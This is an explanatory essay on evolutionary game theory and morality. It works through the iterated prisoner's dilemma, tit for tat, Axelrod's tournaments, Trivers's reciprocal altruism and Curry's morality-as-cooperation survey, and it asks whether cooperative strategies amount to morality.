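# Does cooperation that evolves in games count as morality?

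## The games, the strategies and four claims about morality

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how strategies spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what the others are doing. It took shape in the 1970s, when the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used it to analyse animal conflict. Philosophers and social scientists have since used it to study cooperation, especially why individuals help one another when each could do better, at least in the short term, by accepting help and giving none. In many of the models, selection favours strategies that cooperate with cooperators, retaliate against defectors and return to cooperating when the other player does. Some writers regard such strategies as an early form of morality, and a few as the core of it. Others hold that a strategy in a game lacks what makes conduct moral, whether that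 is concern for other people or the judgment that an act is right. They disagree partly about what happens in the models and partly about what the word "morality" covers.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried out a game of this form in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. Each player's score depends on both choices, and the usual numbers are these:

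| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| You defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The dilemma arises whenever T > R > P > S (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0). Writers on the repeated game usually add that 2R must exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

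The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an everyday example. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each must decide alone whether to hand over their cap. Each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, yet both prefer swapping to not swapping. Trade without enforcement has the same structure, which is one reason philosophers such as David Gauthier have looked to the game for an account of morality. In evolutionary models, the payoffs represent reproductive success or how readily others copy a strategy, and the players need not reason.

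### Repetition and tit for tat

A player's best choice can change if the same two players may meet again. Suppose that after every round, another round follows with probability w. A match then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, and neither player knows which round is the last. If they did know, both would defect in the last round. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round. John Nash distinguished the two cases in his comments on a draft of Flood's report.

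A strategy in the repeated game (the iterated prisoner's dilemma) is a rule that gives a move for every history of play. Tit for tat, which the game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted to the tournaments described below, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It is the textbook example of direct reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped you. Indirect reciprocity, which means helping those with a good reputation for how they treated third parties, needs a different kind of model.

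A population of tit-for-tat players can hold out against a newcomer with a different rule if the newcomer can't score more against tit for tat than tit-for-tat players score against each other. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, so each collects R + wR + w²R + …, which sums to R/(1 − w). Because tit for tat looks back only one move, a newcomer playing against it meets just two situations, one in which tit for tat will cooperate next and one in which it will defect. The best reply can make the same choice each time a situation recurs, so there are only three patterns of play to compare: cooperating throughout, defecting throughout, and alternating between defecting and cooperating.

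Cooperating throughout earns R/(1 − w), the same as the residents earn. Defecting throughout earns T once and P ever after, or T + wP/(1 − w). This is no better than R/(1 − w) as long as

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

Alternating earns T, then S while tit for tat retaliates, then T again, for a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). This is no better than R/(1 − w) as long as

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

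Tit for tat resists invasion when w is at least the larger of the two values, here 2/3, which means matches average at least three rounds.

The result has two limits. The first is that tit for tat is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. Maynard Smith and Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that, once common, a rare alternative cannot invade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the formal condition. The common strategy must score higher against itself than a mutant scores against it, or, if those scores are equal, it must score higher against the mutant than the mutant scores against itself. An unconditional cooperator ties with tit for tat in both comparisons, so such cooperators can accumulate by chance, and defectors can invade a population with enough of them. The second limit is that always defecting is also stable, whatever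 the value of w. In a population of defectors, no one can earn more than P per round, and a lone tit-for-tat player earns less than the defectors because it gets S in the first round and P afterwards.

### From stability to change over time

A model with two stable states needs to describe how a population moves toward one or the other. The most common description is replicator dynamics, which Cressman and Tao (2014), in *The replicator equation and other game dynamics*, call the first and most important dynamics in the field. A strategy's share of the population grows when its average payoff, given the current mix of players, is above the population's average, and shrinks when it is below. The change is faster when the gap is larger. As the mix changes, so do everyone's payoffs. Strategies can spread by inheritance or by imitation, so "evolution" in these models often means cultural change.

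In the one-shot dilemma with random pairing, replicator dynamics drives cooperators to extinction, because both types meet the same mix of partners and defectors do better with every partner. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, argues that every explanation of cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma works by making cooperative moves meet each other more often than they would by chance. Tit for tat does this through memory. Its players cooperate with each other in every round and with a defector only once.

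With w = 0.9 and the payoffs above, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each over a match. A constant defector earns 14 against tit for tat and 10 against another defector, while tit for tat earns 9 against a defector. Tit for tat spreads once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, about 6 percent, and dies out below that. At w = 2/3 the threshold is one third. Skyrms works through a version with slightly different payoffs and w = 0.6, in which even a population split equally between the two strategies ends in universal defection. He concludes that models of this kind explain how cooperation can persist but leave its beginning a mystery, because a population of defectors is just as stable. Some proposals to fill this gap are that cooperation might start among kin, in small clusters of neighbours, or among mutants that share a signal and cooperate only with those who give it. Each adds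 an assumption about the population, and anyone who claims that cooperation really arose in one of these ways would have to show that the assumption held.

### Axelrod's tournaments and his genetic algorithm

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit for tat famous around 1980 with two computer tournaments. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated game and played each one against all the others. The first tournament had 14 entries plus a program that moved at random. The second had 62 entries from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists, as Axelrod recounts in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987). Tit for tat had the highest average score both times. For the second tournament, he announced a 0.346 percent chance that a game would end after any given move, which puts w at about 0.997, far above the 2/3 needed for stability.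 He credited tit for tat's success partly to its being "nice", meaning never the first to defect, and "forgiving", meaning able to return to cooperation after retaliating.

Later work limits what we can conclude from those victories. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving Fortran code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the runs. A more elaborate variant, submitted by Otto Borufsen, won 31 percent, so a different set of random numbers in 1980 might have produced a different winner. The field also suited tit for tat, because entrants knew the results of the first tournament and many wrote programs that resembled the winner or cooperated well with it. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1 percent chance of flipping by mistake, the average rate of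 cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and Borufsen's program, in tenth place, finished ahead of tit for tat. In a field of 272 strategies, most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had produced by automated training. These strategies seem to have gained partly by exploiting weak opponents.

A tournament is not evolution, since people wrote the strategies and nothing reproduced. Axelrod's 1987 experiment came closer. He used a genetic algorithm, a search method that the computer scientist John Holland had modelled on breeding. Axelrod considered strategies that base each move on the last three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible three-round histories. A strategy needs one letter for each history, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to specify the next move. Six more letters encode an imaginary history for the opening moves. This makes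 each strategy a "chromosome" of 70 letters, and there are about 10²¹ of them.

Each run began with twenty random strings. Every string played 151-move games against eight programs from the second tournament, which Axelrod had picked because scores against them predicted scores against the whole field. A string with an average score got one mating, a string one standard deviation above average got two, and a string one standard deviation below got none. Mating cut two parent strings and joined the pieces to make two offspring, and occasionally a letter changed at random. Axelrod repeated this for 50 generations and ran the whole procedure 40 times.

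Most runs ended with strategies much like tit for tat. They kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, defected after an unprovoked defection and resumed cooperation once the other player had done so. In 95 percent of situations they made the same move as tit for tat. In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the typical strategy did substantially better than tit for tat by defecting on the first move and using the response to identify its opponent. It then exploited the one program among the eight that could be exploited and settled into cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod doubted that these strategies would last outside that fixed environment, because in a changing population their victims would dwindle. But the same selection procedure produced both the reciprocators and the exploiters, and strategies spread according to their scores alone.

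In ten further runs, the twenty strings played one another instead of the fixed opponents. Cooperation collapsed at first because few players responded to it and defection scored best. After ten or twenty generations the trend reversed, because strings that reciprocated cooperation did well with each other and lost little to defectors. In this experiment, "cooperation evolved" means that certain letters became common at certain positions in the strings because strings with those letters there had scored well.

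### Two kinds of altruism and two senses of "morality"

Two ambiguities make it easy to read more than that into such a result. One is in the word "altruism". Biological altruism is behaviour that raises another organism's reproductive fitness and lowers one's own, whatever the motive. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is an altruist in this sense. Psychological altruism is caring about another's welfare for that other's sake, and the benefit can be of any kind. Someone who sits with a dying friend shows it without raising the friend's reproductive fitness. Even the biological label fits tit for tat only loosely. Each act of cooperation lowers the player's payoff in that round, but over a long match among reciprocators the strategy raises the player's total, so whether there is a sacrifice depends on whether one counts by the round or by the match.

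The word "morality" similarly has two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes as a persistent source of confusion. In its descriptive sense, which the encyclopedia calls empirical, the word refers to the fact that people judge some acts to be wrong, feel guilt and sympathy, and hold each other to codes. Scientists who ask how morality evolved are using the word in this sense. In its normative sense, the word refers to how one ought to live. Whether morality requires large sacrifices for distant strangers is a normative question, which even a complete survey of every society's beliefs would not settle.

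### Four claims

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to separate four claims that writers on the subject often run together:

1. Evolved cooperation explains the origin of moral behaviour.
2. Evolved cooperation is proto-morality.
3. Evolved cooperation is what morality consists in.
4. Evolved cooperation justifies moral rules.

Each claim needs its own argument. The claim about origins is a historical claim about morality in the descriptive sense. A model can show that selection could have produced reciprocity, but we need evidence about our ancestors to show that it did, and further evidence to connect reciprocity with guilt, blame and other parts of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a rival possibility, that selection never favoured the capacity for moral judgment itself, which arose as a by-product of general intelligence.

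Calling evolved cooperation proto-morality classifies it as a disposition that lacks moral judgment but is a precursor or simpler form of morality. A defender of this classification has to explain what makes the disposition a simpler form of morality and not merely something that came earlier. For example, breathing came before speech and is necessary for it, but is not a simpler form of speech.

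The claim that morality consists in evolved cooperation is much stronger, and history cannot establish it. People may have acquired the ability to count by keeping track of food or rivals, but arithmetic is not about food or rivals. The claim requires a theory on which morality consists entirely of the rules of mutually beneficial cooperation. Such a theory could be true even if people had reached those rules by reasoning and selection had played no part.

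The claim about justification concerns morality in the normative sense. We cannot infer whether anyone should act on a disposition from the fact that it spread because it was advantageous, unless a further premise connects the two. Skyrms writes that his own evolutionary analysis "does not tell you what to do". He also points out that selection can favour spite, which means harming oneself to harm another, when individuals meet their own type less often than they would by chance. Some strains of the bacterium *E. coli* reproduce less because they make a poison that kills rival strains. In a laboratory dish, where bacteria interact mostly with their neighbours, a clump of the poison-making bacteria can take over. Anyone who thinks that evolution justifies reciprocity has to explain why it does not also justify this poisoning.

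## The case for calling reciprocity an early form of morality

The claim that evolved cooperation is an early form of morality is strongest when it is about animals with feelings rather than strategies in a computer. The argument is roughly that our ancestors lived in groups whose members could gain by helping one another and lose by helping cheats. Selection favoured sympathy, gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats because these feelings kept our ancestors helping partners who helped in return. People still act on these feelings when they do much of what they call right, and other primates seem to share some of them. On this account, human morality is the result of adding memory, language and the opinions of neighbours to these feelings.

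### From social instincts to conscience

Charles Darwin gave an early version of this argument in *The Descent of Man*, proposing that any animal with marked social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company, feel some sympathy for its companions and help them. These instincts are always present, whereas hunger or the desire for revenge passes quickly and is hard to recall vividly. An animal with a good memory would therefore feel dissatisfied when it remembered following a passing desire instead of its social instincts. Darwin's example is the swallow, which sometimes deserts its young when the urge to migrate becomes too strong. If the mother could not stop picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger, he wrote, she would feel an agony of remorse at the end of her journey. Language would then let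 the community express how it wanted its members to act, and sympathy would make them care about its approval. Habit would strengthen all these tendencies.

The rules of such a conscience would depend on the animal's way of life. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. He regarded this as a real conscience with different rules. His account explains why a social and intelligent animal would have a sense of right and wrong, but leaves open whether its rules are good.

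Reciprocity plays only a small part in Darwin's account. He thought that the hope of receiving good in return adds to human sympathy, but he did not think sympathy began there. In the first edition of *The Descent of Man*, he called it absurd to say that the social instincts of the lower animals had developed from selfishness. The historian Piers Hale explains that Darwin appealed instead to parental and filial instincts and to selection among groups. Treating reciprocity itself as an early form of morality requires a further argument, which the biologist Robert Trivers supplied in 1971.

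### How reciprocity could produce moral emotions

Trivers's paper, *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, starts from what two unrelated individuals can gain by helping each other at different times. Suppose a drowning man has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody helps him. If someone jumps in, there is a one-in-twenty chance that both will drown, and otherwise both survive. A rescuer who never needs rescuing himself gains nothing from the risk. But if he is later drowning and the man he saved rescues him at the same risk, each has exchanged a one-in-two risk of death for two risks of one in twenty, or about one in ten altogether.

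A man who is rescued from drowning but never rescues anyone in return does better than one who returns the favour, so the exchange has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Selection will favour helping only if helpers can avoid helping cheats. Trivers argued that several human emotions help us do this. We are moved to help people we like, and we tend to like people who help us, but a cheat can exploit this affection. Anger protects us by making us withdraw our help, or by frightening the cheat into behaving better. Gratitude makes us repay favours, and we feel more of it when the favour cost the giver a lot or did us a lot of good. Sympathy moves us to give more help to people in greater need, who benefit most from it and are likely to be the most grateful.

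Guilt is useful when someone has cheated and others have found out, or soon will. The cheat stands to lose all future help from the partner. A person who feels guilty makes amends and behaves better afterwards, which can save the relationship. Once these emotions exist, faking them can also bring benefits. Someone can pretend to be sorry, or pretend to be angry to get compensation they aren't owed. Trivers expected selection to favour such pretence too, and then to favour suspicion and the ability to recognise real feeling.

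Trivers explains why gratitude would have spread, which does not imply that grateful people calculate what they will get back. *Morality as Natural History* (Curry 2004), a doctoral thesis that builds on this work, takes it for granted that selfish genes will sometimes build selfless people. Defenders of the proto-morality claim need this point because it means selection for reciprocity can produce psychological altruism as well as skill at trading.

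The argument is weaker as an account of how these feelings actually arose. Trivers began with feelings everyone knew people had and showed that selection for reciprocal help could explain them, but other origins could also explain some of them. Guilt, for example, might have begun as a way of appeasing parents or stronger members of the group, and only later have helped people keep up exchanges with equals.

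### Building blocks in other animals

Studies of other species can show whether reciprocity and the moral emotions occur together. In an experiment that Stevens and Duque (2016) describe, nesting pairs of flycatchers (small songbirds) could attack an owl near either of two neighbouring nests, one belonging to a pair that had helped them earlier and the other to a pair that had not. Of 32 pairs, 30 attacked the owl near the neighbours that had helped, and the other two stayed at their own nests. This is direct reciprocity, and the birds take a risk to help. But a flycatcher could behave this way just by remembering which neighbours had helped, without feeling gratitude or resentment.

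The primatologist Frans de Waal looked for the feelings as well as the behaviour. In *Good Natured* (1996) and *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), he argued that we share several building blocks of morality with other primates, including empathy, a tendency to reciprocate, a sense of fairness and ways of making peace. He rejected the view that morality is a thin cultural veneer over a selfish nature. Chimpanzees will put an arm around the loser of a fight, and they share food more readily with a companion who groomed them earlier that day. In an experiment by Sarah Brosnan and de Waal, capuchin monkeys exchanged tokens for pieces of cucumber. Many refused the cucumber after seeing a neighbour get a grape, which capuchins prefer, for the same token.

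The evidence for empathy is better than the evidence for fairness. A chimpanzee that comforts a loser is responding to another animal's distress, and often has no obvious stake in the fight. A capuchin may refuse cucumber only because it has seen better food. Even if it minds the inequality, it is objecting to its own smaller share, whereas people also object when they get too much or when two strangers divide something unfairly. De Waal divided morality into three parts: moral sentiments, social pressure to follow a group's rules, and moral judgment. He found clear parallels to the sentiments in other primates, weaker ones to the social pressure, and little or nothing like the judgment.

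### Morality as solutions to problems of cooperation

Reciprocity is only one kind of cooperation. Curry argues that earlier evolutionary theorists tried to explain all of morality by one or two kinds of cooperation and, when this failed, concluded that evolution could not fully explain ethics. His own theory updates that of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who traced morality to passions that aim at the common good. Curry counts a natural goal as moral only if it serves the common good, so he does not have to say that everything natural is good.

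In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) present the developed theory, morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality consists of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in human social life. This goes further than calling cooperation proto-morality, because it is a claim about what morality is. They derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from game theory and predict that people everywhere will consider each of them morally good. Reciprocity, including tit for tat, solves the problem of people who accept benefits without returning them. The list also includes bravery and deference, because rivals can settle a dispute without a damaging fight if they display their strength and the weaker one gives way.

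To test the prediction, Curry and colleagues turned to a large archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. They used a standard sample of 60 societies, chosen to cover the world's regions and to limit the number that had simply copied their customs from one another. From 603 sources they collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics, norms and related subjects. Two of the authors read every paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the two had found relevant. The three settled their disagreements by discussion and ended with 962 observations:

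| Behaviour | Observed as good | Observed as bad | Societies where observed as good (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft as a sign of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe respect for property as good.

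This is good evidence that people in very different societies approve of these behaviours, though the coding made approval easy to find. Just mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as a positive judgment. Agreement between the independent coder and the authors was moderate overall, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources, because the independent coder had included sharing of all kinds. But the coders only disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed a judgment at all, and never read the same paragraph as approval and disapproval, so stricter coding would have lowered the counts without producing many counterexamples. The absence of a behaviour from a society's record is also weak evidence that people there didn't approve of it, since societies with more paragraphs in the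 archive tended to show more of the seven behaviours.

Reciprocity does not stand out in the results. Approval of it appeared in fewer societies than approval of helping kin or respecting property, and the category included revenge as well as returning favours. Curry and colleagues note that positive reciprocity was relatively rare compared with duties to family, group and superiors. They could record only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or which value took priority when two conflicted.

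An article in the online magazine TVOL (2018) draws a much broader conclusion from the study, that morality is "always and everywhere a cooperative phenomenon". The study could not show this, because it looked only for seven kinds of cooperation and found that people praise them. Researchers would have to collect everything that people morally praise or condemn and find cooperation behind all of it. They came across moral views about chastity, hard work, truth-telling and what the gods expect, but did not code them.

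Commentators in the same journal made this objection too. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed to rules about sex and the treatment of the dead. He doubted that people outraged by a man having sex with a pig are upset because the man is a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that would benefit both sides. The philosopher David Wong suggested that morality also offers ideals of a worthwhile life, which can require more than cooperation does.

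In their reply, Curry and colleagues propose cooperative explanations for many of these cases. Rules about corpses may protect public health, and rules about sex may help couples raise children and keep rivals from fighting. They also allow that some moral rules are by-products of cooperative strategies, or cooperative strategies gone wrong. Some of these explanations may be right. But if any rule without a cooperative purpose can be called a by-product or a failed attempt at cooperation, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Its defenders would need to predict, before studying a society, which rules it will treat as moral and which as mere custom.

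### Precursor or lesser degree

Even if the moral emotions did evolve for cooperation, calling them proto-morality can mean two different things. It can mean that they came before morality and became part of it, as breathing came before speech and became part of it without being a form of speech itself. Or it can mean that an animal with these emotions already has a little morality, as an animal with a patch of light-sensitive cells already has a little sight.

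Trivers and de Waal make a reasonable case that reciprocity was a precursor of morality. Defenders of this view have to show that our ancestors had the emotions behind reciprocity before they made moral judgments, and that the judgments grew out of those emotions. Consolation in chimpanzees is some evidence for this, because we may have inherited the response from a common ancestor. Reciprocity in flycatchers is much weaker evidence, since it probably evolved independently of ours.

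Some philosophers object to the degree reading because they think morality begins only with a certain kind of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the required capacity normative guidance, the ability to be motivated by judgments about how people ought to act. This ability is also central to Philip Kitcher's account of ethics as a human invention for repairing failures of altruism.

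In a reply printed in de Waal's *Primates and Philosophers*, Christine Korsgaard argues that morality depends on what she calls normative self-government, the ability to assess one's own motives. An animal's fear and purpose explain why it runs from a predator. A frightened person can also notice that fear is making her want to run, ask whether fear is a good reason to run, and stay if she decides it is not. A chimpanzee that became kinder would be no closer to having this ability, because kindness is a motive rather than a way of assessing motives.

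Richard Joyce argues in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that morality requires judgments about what one ought to do. He imagines a community of loving people who all want peace and never feel like hurting anyone. These people need not think that violence is forbidden, so Joyce concludes that a strong dislike of harming others is not yet a moral judgment. Bloom makes a similar point against Curry and colleagues when he asks why people regard cooperation as a duty and not just as something pleasant, like ice cream. Joyce nevertheless thinks that selection for cooperation may well have produced the capacity for moral judgment, so he can accept the precursor reading while rejecting the degree reading.

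The fact that evolution is gradual does not answer Joyce or Korsgaard, because a gradual process can still cross a threshold, as water does when it is heated to boiling. A defender of the degree reading has to name something that belongs to morality itself and show that other animals have less of it. Reciprocity alone is not enough, because the flycatchers have plenty of it. Concern for others is a better candidate, and so is anger on behalf of a third party, since it no longer depends on one's own losses. Volkov, in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, defends a lower threshold by tying morality to emotions and identifying emotions by their function. That makes it easier to find morality in a model, but the function of anger has to include more than withholding help from defectors. Otherwise, even the tit-for-tat strategy would count as angry.

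Defenders of a threshold, too, have to show that moral judgment is necessary for morality and not simply reserve the word for creatures that have it. Some readers will think that Joyce's loving people lack only the vocabulary of morality. Defenders also have to say whether judgment itself comes in degrees. Darwin set his own threshold by defining a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them, and he declined to call it moral when a dog drags a child out of the water. Yet he explained that capacity as a product of memory, sympathy and sensitivity to the opinions of others, all of which an animal can have to a greater or lesser extent.

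Guilt is a useful test for both sides. If it is only discomfort that makes a cheater repair a relationship, an animal could feel it without any idea of wrongdoing, and Trivers's account could explain it without explaining moral judgment. If guilt includes the thought that one has done wrong, as Joyce holds, the account must also explain how selection produced that thought, and why discomfort and a fear of losing partners would not have worked just as well. As part of an answer, Curry and colleagues suggest that people who want to cooperate must persuade others to accept the same rules, and that calling an act wrong is more persuasive than saying one dislikes it. This may explain moral judgment, but only in animals that can argue about how to live together.

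## Words such as "nice" and "forgiving" for simple strategies

Apes may have some of the feelings we usually describe with words such as "forgiving" and "resentful". Game theorists use many of the same words for strategies in computer tournaments, although these strategies have no feelings. There is nothing wrong with giving an ordinary word a technical meaning, but people may mistake a result about the technical meaning for a result about the ordinary one.

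### Axelrod's definitions

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) defines "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving" while explaining why some programs did well in his tournaments. In a short article adapted from the book, with the same title, he adds "clarity" as a fourth property and calls readiness to retaliate "provocability".

| Word | A strategy is this if it | A person is this if they |
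|---|---|---|
| Nice | is never the first to defect | are kind and considerate |
| Retaliatory | defects immediately after an "uncalled for" defection | strike back at someone for an injury |
| Forgiving | tends to cooperate in the moves after the other player has defected | give up resentment towards someone who wronged them |
| Clear | follows a pattern the other player can recognise and adapt to | get across what they mean |

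A program can be nice in Axelrod's sense without being nice in the ordinary sense. Games in the first tournament lasted 200 moves, and Axelrod counted a program as nice even if it defected first in the last few. We would not call a shop assistant nice if she was honest all year and then took all the money from the till on her last day. Another nice program, FRIEDMAN, responded to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game.

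The technical meaning of "forgiving" is even further from the ordinary one. A woman may forgive a friend who never repaid a loan and still refuse to lend him money again. She may also keep lending to a customer she has not forgiven, because she needs his business. Axelrod's definition covers only whether she lends again. By that definition, unconditional cooperation is the most forgiving strategy, although it makes the same move whether or not the other player has defected.

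Axelrod admits that he has not defined "uncalled for" precisely. When people decide whether an injury was uncalled for, they ask who started the quarrel and whether there was a good reason. Tit for tat defects after every defection by the other player, even one that was retaliation for its own. Axelrod describes a game against JOSS, a program that copied tit for tat except that it defected 10 percent of the time after the other player cooperated. JOSS's unprovoked defection on move 6 started a series of alternating retaliations. After JOSS made another unprovoked defection on move 25, both programs defected for the rest of the game. They scored 236 and 241, but would have scored 600 each with steady cooperation.

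Axelrod does not claim that successful players are virtuous. In the short article, he writes that they need not be rational, altruistic or trusting, and need not know why their strategies work.

### Strategies as four probabilities

We can see how little these words stand for by writing the strategies as numbers. Each round has four possible outcomes from a player's point of view: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, describe a strategy that remembers only the last round by giving its probability of cooperating after each outcome:

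| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | 1 − c/b | 1 | 1 − c/b |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the row for generous tit for tat, c is what the player loses by cooperating and b is what the other player gains. If c is 1 and b is 3, the strategy cooperates after a defection two-thirds of the time. Its "generosity" consists of replacing two zeros in tit for tat's list with two-thirds. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) nevertheless lists it among "retaliatory" strategies "designed to punish", because it still sometimes defects after a defection. Grim trigger is the rule that FRIEDMAN followed. Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned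 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1.

A complete description also needs the opening move, so *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) writes win-stay lose-shift as five numbers, (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). If every number is 0 or 1, there are 2⁵ = 32 strategies. A nice strategy must have a 1 for the opening move and a 1 after CC. The other three numbers can be either 0 or 1, so eight of the 32 are nice, including grim trigger and unconditional cooperation.

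### A nice strategy that exploits cooperators

Suppose that win-stay lose-shift is playing an unconditional cooperator and defects by mistake in round 4:

| Round | Win-stay lose-shift | Unconditional cooperator | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C | 3 and 3 |
| 4 (mistake) | D | C | 5 and 0 |
| 5 | D | C | 5 and 0 |
| 6 | D | C | 5 and 0 |

The outcome of round 4 is DC, and win-stay lose-shift has a 0 after DC, so it defects again. The outcome stays DC in every later round until one of the players makes another mistake. Tit for tat has a 1 after DC and would have cooperated again in round 5. Yet win-stay lose-shift is nice by definition, because the rule never calls for defecting first.

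When win-stay lose-shift plays a cooperator and both make rare mistakes, each mistake by either player switches win-stay lose-shift from cooperating to defecting or back. Over a long match, it therefore defects in about half the rounds. It averages about 4 points a round, and the cooperator averages about 1.5.

This exploitation helps win-stay, lose-shift to last. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported its unexpected success in simulations with mutation and selection. One of its advantages is that two players who use it recover from mistakes. After a mistake, both defect once and then both cooperate. Tit for tat cannot correct mistakes, as Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak point out in *Tit-for-tat or Win-stay, Lose-shift?* (2007). Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern.

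Win-stay lose-shift also protects against a build-up of unconditional cooperators, which can leave a tit-for-tat population open to defectors. In a population of win-stay lose-shift players who sometimes make mistakes, unconditional cooperators earn only about half as much as everyone else, so they do not accumulate. Baek and colleagues found that win-stay lose-shift worked best among strategies with one round of memory when cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only slightly. Anyone who takes this as evidence that being nice is advantageous should add that exploiting people who always cooperate is advantageous too.

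Later labels can mislead in the same way. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) and *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) both build on their work. An "extortionate" strategy secures the larger share of any gain over mutual defection, while a "generous" one bears the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. One extortionate strategy cooperates with probability 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 or 0, depending on the previous round's outcome. With Axelrod's payoffs, its average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other player's does. The other player can do better only by giving the extortionate player a still larger gain, but the extortionate player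 makes no threat, unlike a human extortionist.

An unconditional cooperator averages about 1.9 points a round against this "extortionate" strategy. Against win-stay lose-shift, it would average 3 if players never made mistakes, but it averages only 1.5 when both sides make rare mistakes. With such mistakes, the cooperator therefore does better against the "extortionate" strategy than against the "nice" one.

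### Replacing the words with neutral names

Computer scientists had a similar problem in their own programs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the artificial intelligence researcher Drew McDermott (1976) made fun of his field's bad habits, including what he called "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that these are names that describe what a programmer would like part of a program to do rather than what it does. "Understand" is one example.

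Axelrod says that DOWNING, a program in his first tournament, was based on "a deliberate attempt to understand the other player". DOWNING estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after DOWNING defected. It then chose the moves that would score best if those estimates were right. This may be a small part of understanding someone, but using the word "understand" does not show that it is.

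One way to guard against wishful names is to replace them and see which conclusions still follow. *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games* (2014) numbers the 32 strategies, and tit for tat is number 11. We can call it Rule 11 and call the two moves "left" and "right" instead of "cooperate" and "defect". Rule 11 plays left first and then copies the other player's last move, and it resists newcomers under the same conditions as before. The new names don't affect the mathematics, but they do affect the four claims about morality.

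Renaming the strategies does not change the support for the claim that evolved cooperation explains the origin of moral behaviour. If the moves are called "left" and "right", the model still shows how selection could maintain a habit of returning left for left. Trivers linked that habit to gratitude and guilt through an argument about human emotions, which does not depend on the strategies' names.

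The tournaments alone do not support the claim that evolved cooperation is proto-morality, because nothing about Rule 11 suggests a simpler form of conscience. This argument does not affect the evidence from chimpanzees that comfort each other.

Someone who thinks morality consists in mutually beneficial cooperation can still point out that two players get 3 points each if both play left and only 1 each if both play right. This benefit does not depend on what the moves are called. But the scores do not show that morality consists in such cooperation.

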